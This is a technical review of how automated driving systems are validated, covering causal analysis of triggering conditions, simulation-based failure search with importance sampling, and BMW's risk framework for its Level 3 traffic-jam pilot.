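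Adee points out that a team with a limit of 80% would wrongly accept the system if it used the first figure, 79%. Whether accepting it would be wrong depends on what the limit is for. If the recordings represent the roads where the car will drive, 79% is the share of hidden cars that the system will miss in this patch, and that is the right figure to compare with a statistical target. The 95% is more useful to a developer who wants to know how much harm occlusion does, or to a manufacturer that plans to sell the car in a region with less traffic.

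The adjustment also depends on the diagram being right. Adee acknowledges that a third condition, missing from the network, might cause the effect attributed to traffic density. Recordings alone can't rule this out. On a test track, engineers could park a van in front of a car in light and heavy traffic and compare the results.

### Measuring how much a condition matters

Neurohr (2023), of the German Aerospace Center, applies causal theory to a whole driving system in *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions*. The approach builds on *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Koopmann et al., 2022), which combines a causal diagram with a description of the traffic situation to which it applies. Analysts can then use the size of a condition's effect to decide whether to study it further. Knowing the cause also helps them choose a remedy,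 because a general precaution may reduce the danger but make the car drive inefficiently when the precaution isn't needed.

Neurohr's example takes place in the CARLA driving simulator. A car goes straight through a junction, and a cyclist turns left without giving way. The simulator ran 900 variations of the speeds, starting points, parked cars and weather. Danger is measured by the braking that the car needs, and the *average causal effect* of a condition is a difference between two averages:

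effect = average braking needed if the condition is imposed − average braking needed if it is removed

Parked cars that hid the cyclist raised the required braking by 2.01 m/s² (82%), from about 2.5 to 4.5 m/s². Low light had a smaller effect, raising it by 0.85 m/s² (28%) compared with bright light. The calculation can therefore rank conditions by the size of their effect, which a plain list does not show.

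For heavy rain, the effect was −0.03 m/s², practically zero. Neurohr explains that CARLA didn't implement the effect of rain, and concludes that the simulation failed on this point. Someone who saw only the number might rule out rain as a triggering event. A causal diagram can't prevent this mistake, because its probabilities come from the same simulation.

The diagram is more useful for some conditions than for others. The simulator chose the weather at random, so comparing wet and dry runs would have been enough without the diagram. But whether parked cars hide the cyclist depends partly on where the car and the cyclist start, and those starting positions can affect the required braking in other ways. The analyst has to adjust for such influences.

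On real roads, few conditions vary at random, so adjusting for confounders matters more. According to Neurohr, this requires measurements of the relevant conditions during the drive, enough data to estimate their probabilities, and a car that recognises the traffic situation so that it can start recording. Nobody can plan to measure a condition they haven't thought of, so causal analysis can only check triggering events that someone has already suggested.

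### A cyclist on an elevated road

Zhu uses both experts and recorded drives to find difficult conditions. Her expert method, Scenario-based Hazard and Fault Analysis (SHFA), starts with a drive, which can be one where nothing went wrong. In the published example, a car on an elevated road passes a cyclist who has stopped at the edge of the lane. The car should keep its speed and stay in its lane.

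The experts apply HAZOP guide words to these two intended manoeuvres and look up the possible deviations in a table. They find three that would be dangerous here: drifting out of the lane, changing to the lane on the left, and stopping. For each, they fill in a grid of the things in the scene against the stages of the driving function, from receiving information to moving the car.

For the unnecessary stop, they suggested several causes:

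- The slope of the road could send radar echoes along several paths and make the system detect an object that isn't there.
- The cyclist is touching a bicycle rack, so the system could mistake the two for a vehicle across the lane.
- The cyclist's clothing could blend into the background, which would delay detection by the camera.
- A hand gesture could make the system predict that the cyclist is about to return to the middle of the lane.

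The slope and the rack were in the recording, but the experts added the clothing and the gesture. SHFA lets them change details as long as the car's intended manoeuvres stay the same. All of the method's results, including those about the slope and the rack, are suggestions that engineers still have to test.

Zhu's data-driven method starts with *disengagements*, moments when an automated car's system stops driving and a person takes over. It uses records from Volkswagen's test drives and automatically reconstructs the traffic around the car from the list of objects the system detected. The software corrects inaccurate positions, selects the relevant road users, and handles objects that the system falsely detected or missed. Engineers can use the resulting scenario for testing.

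SHFA produces conditions and the software produces scenarios, so counting what each method found and the other missed would compare different things. Someone still has to work out which condition in a reconstructed scenario caused the disengagement. The reconstruction may help find unexpected sequences of movements by several road users, which experts might never think of. It is less suited to finding conditions such as low-contrast clothing, because a list of objects and their positions doesn't normally include them. Correcting the perception errors also removes evidence of what caused them, so a team should keep the original sensor data.

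A fairer comparison would give both methods the same drives. Experts could analyse the half minute before each disengagement without knowing how it ended, and the team could check how often they named the condition later found to be responsible. The cases they missed would show what recordings can add to expert judgement.

Disengagements also reveal only problems that led someone to take over or the system to disengage. If the car misses a vehicle in the next lane without consequence, there is no disengagement to reconstruct. The Bosch method can find such a miss because it compares every detection with a labelled box. However, someone has to supply the labels, whereas disengagements are recorded automatically.

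Both methods depend on what the test cars encountered. In the Bosch data, rain made the lidar only slightly worse, which Adee attributes to the rain having been light. A team can fill this gap by driving in heavy rain, since it knows what is missing. Other gaps are harder to notice. Suppose one car in 50,000 has a mirrored finish that the lidar can't detect. A dataset with 200,508 cars would contain about four of them, and a random fifth of the data would contain fewer than one on average. Even if the test selected the scene, the experts would have only one example. If the test car never encountered a mirrored car, only an expert who thought of one could add it to the list.

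## Searching in simulation for failures of a driving system

A simulator can create situations that a test fleet has never met, such as a pedestrian who turns back halfway across the road. Choosing these situations at random is a slow way to find failures because nearly all of them end safely. A search algorithm uses the result of each simulated run to choose the next one, so it moves towards runs that end in a collision. Engineers don't have to write down the dangerous scenario beforehand, but they do have to decide what the algorithm may change and what counts as a failure.

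### Rewarding likely collisions

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely way a system could fail. Researchers first used it on an aircraft collision avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk.

They set up the search as a *Markov decision process*, a sequence of steps in which a player chooses an action, the situation changes and the player receives a reward. The search algorithm plays the part of the car's surroundings. At each step it chooses how a pedestrian accelerates and how far the car's measurements of the pedestrian are off. The car responds by its own rules, which the algorithm doesn't need to know. The reward has three cases:

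- each step before the end: −log(1 + M)
- a collision: 0
- the end of the run without a collision: −10,000 − 1,000 × distance between car and pedestrian

M, the *Mahalanobis distance*, measures how unusual the chosen action is. For a single quantity, it is the number of standard deviations from the expected value. Koren and colleagues expect pedestrians to keep walking as before and sensors to measure exactly, so any departure lowers the algorithm's score. The term for the distance between car and pedestrian helps at the start of the search, when no run ends in a collision, because a near miss scores better than a wide one.

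In an example with invented figures, a pedestrian who walks straight ahead misses the car by 2 m, and the run scores −12,000. If the pedestrian drifts towards the car with M = 1 in each of ten steps and the car hits them, the run scores −10 × log 2, or about −6.9. If the pedestrian walks normally for nine steps and then lurches into the car with M = 20, the run scores −log 21, or about −3.0.

The algorithm would therefore prefer the lurch, although the drift is far more likely. In the normal distribution that Koren and colleagues assume for pedestrians, the logarithm of the probability is −M²/2 plus a constant. Leaving out the constant, which is the same for both collisions, this gives −5 for the drift and −200 for the lurch. They call their reward a proxy for probability, but here it ranks the two collisions in the wrong order. Using −M²/2 in the reward at each step would correct the ranking.

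### Whose fault the collision is

The car in the experiment drives at up to 40 km/h. It treats the nearest pedestrian on the road as a vehicle ahead and ignores anyone who hasn't left the kerb. Koren and colleagues chose this weak driving model to see whether the search would exploit it. They compared two search algorithms. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible actions and explores the promising branches further, while deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose the actions.

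| Situation | Best score, tree search | Best score, neural network | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting 2 m from the middle of the car's lane | −131 | −62 | 491 million | 0.8 million |
| One pedestrian, starting 4 m away | −38 | −1.7 | 1.85 million | 0.8 million |
| Two pedestrians, starting on opposite sides | −161 | −52 | 1,610 million | 1 million |

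In all three situations, the collisions that the neural network found were more likely. Koren and colleagues report that the network needed less than 1% of the steps, but their figures support this only for the first and last rows. In the middle row it needed 43%.

The middle row is also the only one in which the car is blamed for the collision. The score is close to zero because the pedestrian does hardly anything unusual. They walk towards the road at a normal pace, but the car doesn't react to them until they step off the kerb, when it has too little time to brake. An engineer can add this to the list of triggering events and make the car monitor people beyond the kerb. In the other two situations, the pedestrian walks into the path of the car, and the developer can't learn from the collision what to improve.

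Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, describe this as a general tendency of the method, which finds collisions that no car could avoid and keeps finding the same type. They built knowledge about driving into the reward and obtained a larger and more varied set of failures. Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, which requires a formal definition of blame. A failure doesn't have to involve a collision. For the emergency brake in the ISO example, a team could reward the algorithm whenever the car brakes for no reason.

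Developers can also use such a search after retraining a learned component. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) presents a differential version, which looks for situations where one system fails and another doesn't. If a team runs the old and new networks side by side, this version can find failures that the retraining introduced.

### Importance sampling

Adaptive stress testing doesn't show how often the car would crash on the road. The algorithm steers the simulation toward collisions, so the share of runs that end in one depends on how well it searches. To obtain a rate, the team has to know how much more likely the simulator made each event and correct for it, as importance sampling does.

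Suppose another driver cuts in sharply in 1 of 10,000 ordinary runs, and the tested car crashes in 1 of 10 of these cases and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is 1 in 100,000 runs, so a team would need about 3 million ordinary runs to see 30 crashes. Now the simulator makes the driver cut in during half of all runs. In 1,000 runs there are about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes. Each run with a cut-in gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, because cut-ins are 5,000 times as common in the test as on the road:

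raw crash rate = 50 / 1,000 = 5%

weighted crash rate = 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000

The weighted rate is *unbiased*, meaning that it is correct on average over many repetitions of the test, as long as every event that could lead to a crash has some chance of occurring in the test. If the simulator never let anyone brake hard, for example, weighting could not account for the crashes that hard braking leads to.

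The method works less well when the simulator changes many things at once, because the weights multiply. If it makes each of 20 manoeuvres twice as likely, a run that contains all 20 has a weight of about one in a million, while a run with only a few of them has a far larger weight. A few runs can then determine the result. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by changing as little as possible.

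Feng and colleagues simulate highway traffic that copies the behaviour of human drivers recorded in Michigan. Once a second, for each manoeuvre that each car near the tested one could make, the program multiplies how often human drivers make that manoeuvre in the same situation by the probability that it will cause a crash. It then adds up the results for each car. The car with the highest total may then drive more dangerously, while the others drive as the recorded drivers did. The program changed only about 1.5% of the manoeuvres near the tested car. The researchers justify changing one car at a time by pointing out that most crashes involve only one or two vehicles.

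One of the two driving models that Feng and colleagues tested had an accident every 8.7 km in the altered traffic. Weighting the accidents, each by about 1/285,000 on average, turned this into a rate of one per 2.5 million km. Testing in ordinary simulated traffic gave the same rate within the precision of the test, but took about 56 million km, compared with 9,300 km in the altered traffic. Feng and colleagues put the speed-up at about 6,000 times.

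The 56 million km of unaltered traffic contained about 23 accidents, and the 9,300 km of altered traffic about 1,070. Reaching the same precision took almost 50 times as many accidents in the altered traffic because their weights were so unequal. The speed-up also depends on the tested car. It was only about 500-fold for the other driving model, which had three times as many accidents per kilometre.

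### The dense reinforcement learning experiment

In a further step, published in *Nature* in March 2023, Feng and colleagues at the University of Michigan trained neural networks to decide when other vehicles should do something dangerous. This was difficult because most driving contains nothing for such a network to learn from. Liu and Feng (2022) explain the problem mathematically in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. A network learns by estimating which small changes to its settings would improve the result. If only one moment in a million affects the result, the other moments add random noise to the estimate but no information. Under a simplifying assumption, leaving those moments out reduces the variance of the estimate by a factor of at least a million.

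*Dense reinforcement learning* deletes the uncritical moments from each recorded run, joins the critical ones together, and passes the reward for a crash back along this shortened chain. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) describe the method and use a simpler version of it in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*. Liu and Feng point out that near misses have to stay in because the network also needs to learn which situations the tested car survives.

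Tsinghua University's *Accelerated crash tests for autonomous vehicles* describes an experiment in which a Lincoln MKZ hybrid running the open-source driving software Autoware drove among simulated vehicles on a 4 km highway track and on urban test tracks. Because the car and the road were real, the test included the car's actual steering and braking. But its cameras and laser scanners couldn't detect the simulated vehicles, so the test examined the car's decisions, not its ability to detect other cars.

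Accounts of the speed-up differ. Tsinghua University reports a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) gives a factor of 1,000 in its headline, but a 99.99% reduction in test miles in its text, which is a factor of 10,000. A range this wide is plausible because the speed-up in the earlier study depended heavily on the car being tested.

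### When the stand-in drives too carefully

The simulator has to predict how the tested car will react in order to identify dangerous manoeuvres. Feng and colleagues had no access to the car's inner workings in their 2021 design, so they used simple formulas for driver behaviour as a stand-in. Yang and colleagues, including Feng, later tested one driving model with a more cautious stand-in, and the estimated crash rate did not converge to the true value. The stand-in avoided crashing in situations where the tested model crashed, so the simulator treated those situations as harmless and rarely produced them.

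In the cut-in example, suppose that in 1 of 50,000 runs the tested car also crashes when the car ahead brakes gently, which the stand-in handles. The true crash rate is then 3 in 100,000. The simulator leaves gentle braking as rare as it is on the road, so 1,000 runs have a 98% chance of containing no such crash. If they contain none, the team again estimates 1 in 100,000, a third of the true rate. In the other 2% of cases, the estimate is usually far too high. Runs without a cut-in are half as common in the test as on the road and therefore count double, so one crash among them raises the estimate to about 1 in 500.

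The weighting is still unbiased in theory, because the errors cancel out over a very large number of tests. But a team that runs only one test will most likely get a wrong but reassuring figure.

Yang and colleagues combined three stand-ins with normal, aggressive and cautious driving styles. For all three driving models they tested, the resulting estimate agreed with the one from ordinary simulated traffic and took 27 to 36 times fewer runs. Adjusting the mix to the tested model raised the reduction to between 43 and 46 times. But wherever the tested car is vulnerable, at least one stand-in must be too. This is hard to ensure when the car is driven by a neural network, which may crash in a situation that every formula for driver behaviour handles well.

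### A list entry and a crash rate from one test

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) combine a list of known scenarios with a search. Their Driver Licensing Test covers 14 scenarios, such as a vehicle cutting in, so it is deductive. Their Driving Intelligence Test is inductive because it sends the car through simulated city traffic with occasional dangerous manoeuvres and weights the results. They applied both tests to a recent version of Autoware.

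Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. (The paper's introduction gives eight, but the detailed results show six.) Each scenario consisted of 33 to 84 cases with different speeds and distances, and a single collision meant failing the scenario. Of the 723 cases, 224 (31%) ended in a collision in at least one of three attempts. Liu and colleagues deliberately included more of the difficult cases, so this percentage depends on their selection and is not a crash rate.

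The traffic simulation does give a rate, estimated after about 3,500 laps at 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, or one every 535 km. This is about 1,000 times the rate of human drivers in Michigan. A team could compare such a figure with a statistical target. But the team hardly needs importance sampling for software that crashes this often, since 16,000 km of ordinary simulated traffic would contain about 30 crashes.

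The laps also revealed problems that weren't on the list. In a small roundabout, another vehicle edged slightly into the car's path. Autoware planned a way around it and then got stuck, but only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position. Liu and colleagues reported the problem to the developers, who fixed it. The stop doesn't add to the crash rate, because the car didn't hit anything, but it is a useful entry for the list. An engineer might well classify it as a software fault under ISO 26262 rather than as a functional insufficiency, but the search doesn't distinguish between the two.

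Two other findings concern Autoware's decisions. It didn't slow down for drivers who ignored its right of way until they were already in its path, which led to several crashes. It also stopped for a car facing a red light, because it didn't take traffic lights into account when predicting other vehicles' movements. The testers hadn't known about this limitation, but the Autoware manual already mentioned it.

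ASAM's *Workflows for safety engineers* describes how to turn such a finding into a list entry. ASAM is a standards organisation that maintains OpenSCENARIO, a language for describing driving scenarios. Engineers log the incident, reconstruct what the other road users did, and vary the details one by one to see which matter. For the roundabout, they would shift the other vehicle by small amounts until the car no longer got stuck. They then pass the triggering condition, the situation and the hazardous behaviour to the SOTIF analysis.

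ASAM treats an estimate of how often the scenario occurs as optional, and notes that it usually requires data from outside the simulation. Engineers can easily mistake the number of failures a search finds for the rate at which they would occur in traffic. If the algorithm produces the roundabout problem 40 times in one night, that count reflects how the search works. Estimating how often the car would get stuck in real traffic requires measuring how often drivers edge into a roundabout in that way.

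### Driving models that need camera images

The searches so far mostly change what other road users do, and the driving software receives their positions as numbers. But an *end-to-end model* is a neural network that turns camera images directly into a path or into steering and braking commands, so the simulator has to supply images that change with every decision the model makes.

*Point as Skeleton* (2026) explains that recordings show only what the camera saw on the original drive, so they can't show how the view would change with the model's actions. If the model brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the next image still shows the view from farther ahead. A conventional simulator such as CARLA can draw the correct view, but its images look different from those of a real camera.

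*Cam2Sim* (2026) shows how much a simulator's graphics can affect test results. It rebuilds a recorded city drive in CARLA and replaces the simulator's graphics with images made by *Gaussian splatting*, which represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs fitted to the recordings. In a test on one such drive, a camera-based end-to-end model failed every run with CARLA's own graphics but completed every run with the images based on recordings.

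A search in the plain simulator would have reported a failure on this drive no matter how it changed the traffic, and engineers could have spent weeks looking for a triggering event when the cause was the simulator's graphics. One drive doesn't show how common such false failures are, and the model might still fail on the real street even though it completed the run. The comparison suggests that repeating every failure with a second way of producing the images, before adding it to the list, would be an easy precaution.

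*Point as Skeleton* uses a trained model to generate the camera images one after another from the positions of everything in the simulation. The simulated car can then leave the recorded route, but this brings vehicles and pedestrians into view that the recorded images never showed, and the image model has to generate their appearance without a reference. A search algorithm receives the same reward whether the car crashes because of a weakness in the driving model or because a pedestrian disappeared from the generated images for half a second. If flaws in the generated images easily cause collisions, the search will concentrate on those flaws.

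*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) connects an image generator to traffic that actively creates dangerous situations for the end-to-end model. Speed is a priority for such a platform because diffusion models, a common type of image generator, make each image by removing random noise step by step, and even accelerated versions still need tens of steps. Feng and colleagues' highway crash-rate estimate took 23,200 runs. At 30 m/s and ten images per simulated second, those runs would require about 3 million images for a single camera, which would take one computer five weeks at one second per image. Finding a few failures takes far fewer runs, so a team with an end-to-end model can expect to get new list entries long before it gets a crash rate.

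Tests with real vehicles are still rare and small. Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 on a track, using a dummy car and a dummy child on moving platforms, and it passed all ten cases. Even if these had been a random sample, the failure rate in such cases could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The ten cases came from two of the listed scenarios, so they don't show whether failures found by a search also occur on a track. They also drove a real car running Autoware in their simulated traffic, but they meant the track tests to demonstrate the procedure, not to confirm the crash rate.

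### What the simulator leaves out

A search algorithm can only change what the simulator represents. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated traffic does not test perception, for example with bad weather. Koren and colleagues let the algorithm disturb the sensors, but only by adding small errors to a pedestrian's measured position and speed. Neither search could have found a failure caused by low sun or a metal bridge. Even a condition listed in the simulator may have no effect, as with the heavy rain in Neurohr's experiment.

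The simulation also relies on a model of how other drivers behave. Before testing Autoware, Liu and colleagues checked that the simulated human drivers crashed about as often as real ones, and found rates of 2.93 and 3.00 crashes per million miles, respectively. But these are crashes between human drivers. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, which describes a traffic model from the same group, warns that people might drive differently around an automated vehicle. For example, if they learn that it always gives way, they may cut in more often, and every weight based on the old recordings would be wrong.

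ASAM proposes covering the operational design domain so densely that the tests reveal almost all dangerous situations. Engineers divide each condition into classes, such as visibility below 50 m and from 50 to 150 m, and combine the classes. ASAM hypothesizes that this coverage is dense enough, but the roundabout problem is evidence against that. The problem depended on the exact position of another vehicle, so one test per class would probably have missed it.

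A search that finds no crash is therefore hard to interpret. If a team draws 10,000 runs at random from realistic simulated traffic and sees no crash, it can say with 95% confidence that the car crashes in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such simulated runs. Ten thousand runs chosen by adaptive stress testing don't support this limit, because nobody knows how likely the algorithm was to find a crash if one was possible. It may have converged early on one kind of near miss and never tested anything else.

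Importance sampling can be even more misleading when none of the runs ends in a crash. The estimated crash rate is then zero, and the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero too, because every run had the same result. A cautious stand-in can produce this result even when the car is dangerous.

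## How BMW combined both methods for a Level 3 system

Before selling a self-driving function, a manufacturer has to decide that its imperfect evidence is good enough. BMW made this decision for the Personal Pilot L3, which it introduced in 2024 as an option for the 7 Series. The system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, and the driver may look away from the road until the car asks them to take over. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the method that they say underpinned the system's development, release and regulatory approval.

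The framework works through a catalogue of dangerous scenarios, which is deductive analysis, and estimates statistically how often each one will injure someone. Werling and colleagues use "deductive" and "inductive" in the reliability engineers' sense. Werling works for BMW and the other three for two engineering firms and the Technical University of Munich, so this is largely a manufacturer's account of its own product. There appears to be no published independent assessment. Werling and colleagues warn that they chose the numbers in their examples to explain the method clearly, at the expense of realism, so those numbers don't show how safe the car is.

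### The limit set by human drivers

The overall limit is a *positive risk balance*, meaning the system causes fewer injuries on average than human drivers would. This is one of several possible criteria. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) also lists "generally at least as good as", which compares a new system with existing ones, so a second generation of automated cars would have to match the first.

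Werling and colleagues set separate limits for all injuries, including fatal ones, for severe or fatal injuries, and for deaths. In their example, a billion hours of human driving lead to 750 light injuries, 140 severe ones and 10 deaths. The system must therefore cause fewer than 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours, and fewer still once the company adds a safety factor.

The result depends on which human driving the company uses for comparison. This car should be compared with human driving in dry motorway traffic jams, where collisions happen at lower speeds than on the open motorway. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns against using a national fatality rate for this reason, and adds that the distribution of risk matters too. A system could protect car occupants better than human drivers do but hit more motorcyclists riding between the lanes,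 and still have a positive balance.

Werling and colleagues leave out collisions that other road users cause and the system can't prevent, so the figures for human drivers have to leave out the same kind. The exclusion can still hide a disadvantage of the system. If an attentive driver would have escaped onto the hard shoulder but the system can only brake in its lane, the system's collision isn't counted.

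### From the catalogue to a requirement

To build the catalogue, engineers combine traffic scenarios with things the car could do wrong, such as failing to brake. They use a layered model of the road and its surroundings, a model of how the product should behave, and data from test drives. At this stage they ignore causes, which keeps the catalogue to a manageable size. Rain may make a failure to brake more likely, but Werling and colleagues treat the consequences as the same, so one entry covers failures caused by rain, low sun or a software bug.

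For a brief scenario, the engineers estimate the risk as follows:

injuries per hour = scenarios per hour × probability of wrong behaviour × probability of a collision × probability of an injury

For an ongoing scenario, such as following a lorry, they replace the first two factors with the share of driving time it takes up and the hourly rate of wrong behaviour.

The BMW team first assumes that the car never reacts. In one example, a tree falls between the car and the vehicle ahead about six times per billion hours, and one in ten of these collisions causes a severe injury. That makes 0.6 severe injuries per billion hours, or 0.4% of the limit, and the team accepts the risk without a countermeasure. In another example, automatic lane changes would require a lower failure rate than the planned sensors can realistically achieve, so the team drops the function.

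In the scenario "partially blocked lane", a car has stopped halfway between two lanes. The vehicle ahead steers around it, but the automated car keeps to the middle of its lane and is heading for the obstacle. Fleet data suggest that this happens once every 50 hours. If the car never reacted, every encounter would end in a collision and one collision in ten would kill someone, causing 2 million deaths per billion hours. The team allows at most one death per billion hours from this scenario, a tenth of the human total, so the car may fail to react in at most 1 of every 2 million encounters.

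To estimate such a low probability from whole-car tests, the team would need about 2 million encounters without a failure. With one encounter every 50 hours, that would take about 100 million hours of driving.

### Three sensors and a vote

The team avoids this by giving the car three ways to detect the obstacle. Radar, camera and lidar each have their own neural network, and the car brakes if at least two of the three request it. Each sensor can then be far less reliable than the car as a whole. A false detection by a single sensor can't trigger the brakes either, which matters because needless braking has its own entry in the catalogue. (BMW's actual design is somewhat more complicated.)

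The team re-enacts the blocked lane 1,000 times on a test track, and the sensors miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times. It estimates each sensor's probability of a miss with a Bayesian formula:

estimated probability = (misses + 1) / (tests + 2)

The formula follows from a *prior distribution*, an assumption made before the tests, under which every probability from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. It gives the sensor without a miss a probability of 1/1,002 instead of zero. The other two get 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. (One passage prints all three results ten times too low.) If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the obstacle is

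(1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 3) / 1,002² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

or about 1 in 91,000 encounters. Testing the car as a whole would take roughly 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, so the design reduces the testing by a factor of 100.

It still isn't enough for the blocked lane, because 1 in 91,000 is 22 times the permitted 1 in 2 million. Better sensors could meet the target. By the same formulas, about 2,450 runs in which none of the three missed the obstacle would be enough to show this.

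### Testing several conditions at once

A sensor can also detect the obstacle too late, so the team measures the distance at which each sensor detects it, and experts list the conditions that might shorten this distance. These conditions correspond to ISO's triggering conditions, but Werling and colleagues call them "influence factors" because most vary by degree.

In the example, the experts suggest four conditions: the obstacle's sideways offset, its angle, the speed of the approaching car, and rain. The team first tests them one at a time, keeping the others at their low values. After 100 runs, only offset and speed seem to matter. The team then tests all 16 combinations of high and low values, six times each. These 96 runs show that the angle also matters, especially in combination with speed, and the estimates are about a third more precise.

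Werling and colleagues generated the data from a known formula, so it is possible to check why the first experiment missed the angle. With −1 for a low value and +1 for a high one, the angle contributes

−2 × angle − 2 × angle × speed

At low speed the two terms cancel out, and at high speed they add together. The first experiment varied the angle only at low speed, so more runs would not have revealed the angle's effect. The robot that coped with fog and a wet road separately, but not together, had a similar problem.

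When there are too many combinations to test, the experts choose a subset, usually on the assumption that interactions between many conditions rarely matter.

The team uses the list to decide what to test and the statistics to decide which entries to keep. In another example, the listed conditions explain about half of the variation in detection distance (on a logarithmic scale), and the team treats the rest as random noise. An unlisted condition that varies during the tests becomes part of this noise and so still affects the estimated risk, but one that never occurs on the test track, such as a tanker with a mirrored body, does not.

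### From detection distance to injuries

The team connects these results in a Bayesian network, as Adee and colleagues did for missed cars, but with continuous distributions instead of tables. For each possible encounter, a program draws the speed, how far the obstacle extends into the lane, whether it is a car (72%) or a lorry (28%), and the three detection distances. It then calculates the speed of any collision and uses accident data to estimate the probability of an injury.

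collision speed² = initial speed² − 2 × deceleration × distance left for braking

Suppose the car is driving at 60 km/h, needs half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². With a margin of 1 m, two sensors must detect the obstacle at least 29 m away. If the second one detects it at only 25 m, the car hits the obstacle at about 28 km/h. (The reaction time, margin and detection distance are invented.) The framework keeps the actual distance because a pass/fail test would treat this like a collision at 60 km/h.

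In 100,000 simulated encounters, the probability of a severe or fatal injury averages 5.6 in 100,000 per encounter. At one encounter every 50 hours, that is 1,120 such injuries per billion hours, more than seven times the total for human drivers across all scenarios.

| Scenario | Car's reaction | Injuries per billion hours | Human total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling tree | None | 0.6 severe | 150 severe or fatal |
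| Partially blocked lane | None | 2,000,000 fatal | 10 fatal |
| Partially blocked lane | Brakes if two of three sensors request it | 1,120 severe or fatal | 150 severe or fatal |

At least two sensors miss the obstacle completely in only about 1 of 100,000 encounters, so complete misses can account for at most a fifth of the injuries. Most of the risk comes from late detection. The simulation's margin of error of about 19% covers only random sampling error, not mistakes in the data or in the assumptions about the sensors.

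The team then finds that the car's speed influences the risk more than any other input. A lower speed limit for the whole system would make it unavailable too often, and a shorter reaction time would cause more needless braking. In the fleet data, the obstacle is usually there because the next lane is congested, so the team instead limits how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it. Werling and colleagues say the team sets this limit to keep the system within the total budget, but they don't give the scenario's new contribution. That contribution would have to fall by 87% just to equal the human total, and further to leave room for the other scenarios.

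Finally, the team adds up the contributions of all scenarios and compares the total at each injury level with the human rate. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes the same kind of sum, in which an analyst multiplies crash probability, consequences and exposure for every scenario in the operational design domain and adds the results. Overlapping scenarios make the total too high, and gaps between them make it too low. The team therefore needs exact boundaries, such as how far an obstacle may extend into the lane before the lane counts as fully blocked.

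The sum excludes software bugs. Werling and colleagues see no broadly accepted way to measure software reliability statistically, and rely on the development rules of ISO 26262 to make bugs rare enough. A sum below the human rate therefore shows a positive risk balance only if those rules work.

### How independent the sensors are

The 1,000 track runs can replace 100,000 only if the sensors fail independently. Werling and colleagues justify this assumption on the grounds that the sensors use different physical principles and the three networks are trained on separate data. But they say that radar and lidar can both have trouble telling stationary objects from the background, and the obstacle in the blocked lane is stationary.

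They address this by measuring each sensor's performance in this scenario, so the estimates already reflect how hard a stationary obstacle is to detect. This method doesn't account for causes that affect only some encounters, such as a metal barrier behind the obstacle, unless the team has listed them.

If one in ten misses by the sensor with a miss rate of 2/1,002 had a cause that made another sensor fail too, joint misses would occur in about 1 in 5,000 encounters instead of 1 in 91,000. There would be about an 80% chance of seeing no joint miss in the 1,000 track runs, so the team would probably not notice the dependence. Statistical models for such shared failures exist, but Werling and colleagues concede that the strength of the dependence is hard to estimate when failures are so rare.

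The choice of prior distribution affects the estimate for joint misses much less than the shared cause did. Another common prior gives more weight to probabilities close to 0 and 1, and changes the formula to (misses + ½) / (tests + 1). This lowers the estimate by about half, whereas the shared cause raised it almost twentyfold.

The use of averages is a bigger concern than the choice of prior. For a sensor with no misses in 1,000 runs, the framework uses an average miss rate of 1 in 1,002, but the zero-event formula from the false-braking example gives a 95% upper limit of about 3 in 1,000. Averages are appropriate for adding up expected injuries, but the total lacks the stated confidence that a statistical target requires.

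### Exposure and the dry traffic jam

Each scenario contributes to the total in proportion to its frequency, so the blocked lane's contribution doubles if it occurs every 25 hours instead of every 50. BMW can estimate frequencies from customers' cars because this doesn't require the newest sensors. However, Werling and colleagues acknowledge that frequencies can shift over time, possibly because of automated driving itself. If the automated car leaves a larger gap than most drivers do, more people may try to squeeze in and get stuck between the lanes.

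The restricted operational design domain removes many triggering events. BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It’s Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026) reports that the system doesn't work in rain, in construction zones, at toll plazas or in wintry conditions below 3 °C. As with the American highway chauffeur, the restriction works only if the car detects the limits of its domain. If it fails to detect rain, it will keep driving in conditions that the analysis excluded.

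These restrictions also make the product less useful. BMW dropped the option when it updated the 7 Series in 2026, and said demand was too low to make a profit. auto motor und sport's *BMW streicht Level 3 im 7er zur Modellpflege* contrasts the narrow range of use with the cost of the sensors, validation and monitoring. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW was still not offering the system in November but kept developing it. A version for higher speeds or wet roads might find more buyers, but BMW would need a longer catalogue, more track tests and new human accident figures for comparison.

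### Scenarios missing from the catalogue

In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Skoglund and colleagues regard a complete set of top-level safety requirements as key to ensuring safety. Werling and colleagues say they know of no approach that is guaranteed to find every hazard scenario, and they combine systematic methods with field data to make omissions less likely.

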